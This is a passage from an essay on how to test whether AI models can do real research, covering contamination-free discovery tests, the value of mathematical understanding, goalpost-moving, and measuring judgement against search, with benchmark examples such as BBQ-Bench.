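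The difficulty is contamination, because any model trained on ordinary text has material about Deligne's proof in its training data. A rule against citing outside theory wouldn't help much, since a model trained on the theory could write it out in full. The test needs either a model trained without the relevant mathematics or a proof so unlike Deligne's that memory can't explain it.

A pass under those conditions would be overwhelming evidence of hard human-level thinking, but a failure would be almost no evidence against it. Mathematicians building on each other's work took 58 years to prove the conjecture, so even a very able system might fail.

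### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model that learns only from what people knew before general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, can discover the theory itself. Checking the answer would be easy because physicists know the equations. They also know that the theory explains a small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, that Newton's theory does not explain.

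Preparing the model would be much harder. Its training data would have to exclude everything published after the cut-off, including modern introductions to old books and catalogue entries with the wrong date. The remaining text would be a small fraction of what today's models are trained on, so a failure might mean only that the model had too little training data to become competent at anything.

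The people running the test also know the answer, as they did when Google's co-scientist worked on the bacterial genes, so their prompt could give part of it away. If they ask the model to reconcile gravity with Einstein's earlier theory of relativity, they have already chosen the problem for it, and choosing the problem was a large part of his achievement. Suggesting the geometry of curved spaces would give away more. But Einstein learned about that geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann, so a strict test that left out this hint would deny the model help that he had.

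General relativity is also only one discovery. A better experiment would use several cut-off dates and perhaps thirty discoveries, some large and some small, with neutral prompts written before anyone tried them on a model. This experiment would give a success rate, and results on the small discoveries would be informative even if the model missed all the large ones.

### One textbook

A commenter replying to Ruthenis proposed a more modest test. It would use a model that is as large and well trained as possible, but with general relativity removed from its training data. The model would get one textbook on the subject and unlimited time, then attempt research tasks that a competent graduate assistant could do. The commenter expects language models to fail, because the hard part of such work is finding the right way to set up a problem, and models need far more than one book to learn a subject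 in that depth.

This looks like the most informative of the proposals because physics students regularly manage it. Suppose an able model would pass 80% of the time and any other model 5% of the time. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model is able by 16, and a failure would multiply them by 0.21. Someone who started at 50% would end up at 94% after a pass or 17% after a failure. Failing the Einstein test would be much weaker evidence, because almost every physicist alive in 1914 would have failed it.

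The main drawback of this test is its cost, since only a few companies could afford to retrain a leading model on data that leaves out one branch of physics. A university could run the test with a small model, but if that model failed, the failure could easily be blamed on its size.

### New theories and good questions

Another possible standard is that the model produces a theory that other people adopt. This is close to what sceptics say they want, but adoption is slow and depends on more than merit. Mathematicians have to find the theory, believe it is worth their time and teach it to students. Some might ignore a good theory or adopt a poor one because an AI wrote it.

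Choosing a fruitful problem would be easier to test. Researchers could collect questions from models and experienced scientists, remove the names, and give both sets to research groups with the same funding. After three years, specialists who still don't know the source of each question would judge the resulting research. The wait is necessary because an immediate judgement would measure only whether a question sounds good. METR's staff made an immediate judgement when they found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

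A quicker version would use a model whose training data stops several years ago. The model would see fifty questions that were open at that date and predict which ones led to the most later work. This would measure whether a model can recognise a good question, though not whether it can think of one. The test would also reward the model for predicting which topics become fashionable, since a question can attract a lot of work without deserving it.

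### Is understanding the real product?

All these proposals are tests of what a model can produce, but some mathematicians think even a great theorem is the wrong thing to look for. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the measure of success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem from an unpublished paper of his that he considers his second-best result. He knew it was true as soon as he conceived of it, it was easy to state, and the proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians later used his definitions in a 700-page book. Bessis used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, and his reputation came from settling the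 conjecture rather than from the definition.

If Bessis is right that all the difficulty in his work lay in coming up with the definitions, a benchmark built from that theorem would leave out the hard part, because the examiner would have to supply the definitions to state the problem.

Mathematicians' habit of proving the same theorem again also suggests that they want more than the truth of a statement. *Mathematical understanding* makes this point and gives an example from the ancient mathematician Diophantus. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares, $2^2+1^2$ and $3^2+2^2$, and so is their product, since $65 = 7^2+4^2$. This always works, because

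$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2+(ad+bc)^2$$

Anyone can confirm the formula by multiplying out both sides, but that doesn't explain where it came from, which the complex numbers in the unit distance proof do. The length of $a+bi$ is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their lengths. Squaring the lengths gives the formula. Lean would accept either proof, and a benchmark would score them the same.

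Tao says the difference matters more now because AI can solve hard problems without the other work that used to accompany a solution. In the past, someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, trained students and helped others understand the subject, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of all this work. Tao describes five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting the community to absorb it, and working it into the field's standard theory. He considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the least suited to AI.

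He also suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result, even if Lean has verified the proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it with proper credit to earlier work. By that rule, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not ready to publish.

Researchers could test models by Thurston's standard by randomly dividing graduate students into two groups. One group would learn a recent theorem from a model's explanation and the other from a good mathematician's. Both groups would then try a related problem that neither explanation mentions, and their success would be the score. Asking the students which explanation they preferred would be a mistake because, as Tao warns, a very polished proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from. It may present the difficult steps as smoothly as the routine ones, so the reader doesn't know where to slow down.

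### Does this move the goal?

Some sceptics have changed the test because models passed the old one. Wyeth's condition in 2025 was a proof that mathematicians cared about, and it would be unfair to tell him now that he should have asked for a new theory. In August, Schneier (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*. The same article mentions Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which succeeded three months later. Anyone who still defends Schneier's judgement has to be referring to an ability other than solving famous problems.

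But the emphasis on understanding is much older than the models. Thurston wrote before any of them existed. An essay in Boston Review reports that the word "understand" appeared in the abstracts of nine in ten grant proposals that one mathematics department sent to the US National Science Foundation in one year. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that theorems were always the residue of mathematical work, and that the profession had begun to mistake them for the product long before AI. In the 2025 discussion of Aaronson's proof, one participant predicted that models might prove conjectures but would not invent concepts, so that person isn't changing the standard by saying the same thing today.

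The charge is fair against people who adopt a new standard only after the old one stops supporting their view. They can avoid it by writing the standard down beforehand, as Wyeth did, with a date and a way to decide whether it has been met.

A second reply is that nobody tests human researchers like this. One commenter told Wyeth that fewer than 0.1% of people ever produce a truly novel insight at the edge of knowledge. Most mathematicians with secure jobs have never founded a theory, and we don't conclude that they can't think. If 2% of able researchers build a theory that others adopt, failing to build one multiplies the odds that a researcher is able by at least 0.98, so it is practically no evidence against their ability.

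So a model's failure to match Galois doesn't show that it can't do research. But models shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt that a university gives a mathematician with a few good papers, because, as with the bar exam, success at one task is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. Each ability therefore needs its own test, and the fair comparison in each is an ordinary working researcher.

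### Searching and thinking

The objection that a model found a proof by search and not by thinking matters only if the two differ in some way we can observe. Some people would raise this objection if a company ran 10,000 agents for several days and one of them found a proof, however good the proof was.

Suppose a proof needs 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options at each, and nobody learns whether the choices were right until the end. Blind guessing needs about $10^{20}$ attempts on average, which is too many to be practical. A system that picks the right option half the time needs about a million attempts, and one that picks it 80% of the time needs about 87. All three are searching, but the last one has good judgement, and we can tell this from the number of attempts without looking inside the system.

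People search too, and a mathematician who tries six approaches has probably rejected dozens of others without noticing. If "thinking" means choosing well among possible steps, it differs from search in degree, and can be measured by the number of attempts needed per success. One success after few attempts may be luck, so it is more revealing to measure how that number grows as problems get longer. A solver that gets each choice right 80% of the time needs about 7,500 attempts on average to get 40 choices in a row right, and one that gets each choice right 50% of the time needs about a trillion.

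If someone confirmed each correct choice straight away, even blind guessing would finish the task within 200 tries. A task with frequent, reliable feedback can therefore hide poor judgement. Lean gives only part of that feedback, since it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

A task can expose the difference by limiting the number of tries. Wu, Zhang and Zhang did this in BBQ-Bench, where a model must work out 20 hidden rules by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. One rule returns 1 if a number is prime, and another shifts the letters of a word. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.5%, better than a group of 12 first-year students at MIT. It identified the rule $6x^3-9x^2+2x+3$ from four inputs, the fewest that can determine a cubic, so it can't have been testing formulas against a lot of data.

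On a rule that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its alphabetical rank, the older GPT-4.1, by contrast, kept submitting words whose letters were already in alphabetical order. It formed a false theory that fitted those words and failed to detect that a later word contradicted it. It also did worse with more data. Given only the starting examples, it guessed the rule in 13 of 200 tries, but across ten longer runs it was right in only 4 of 182 rounds.

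Wu and colleagues concede that these puzzles may be only weakly related to real research, where hypotheses are messier and measurements contain errors. Some models also worked out what the rule was about from the test questions. But the same limit would work on harder material. In a biology project, for example, an agent could be allowed twenty laboratory tests and scored on how much it learned from each.

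A person who finds a proof by understanding something new should solve the next related problem faster, so researchers could also test whether an agent does. They could give it five related open problems, let it keep its own notes, and compare the compute it uses on the fifth with what a fresh copy uses without the notes. If the notes made no difference, the agent probably solved the earlier problems without finding an idea that carries over. If the agent with notes needed only a tenth as much compute, it would be hard to dismiss its first success as mere search, and the notes might interest mathematicians.
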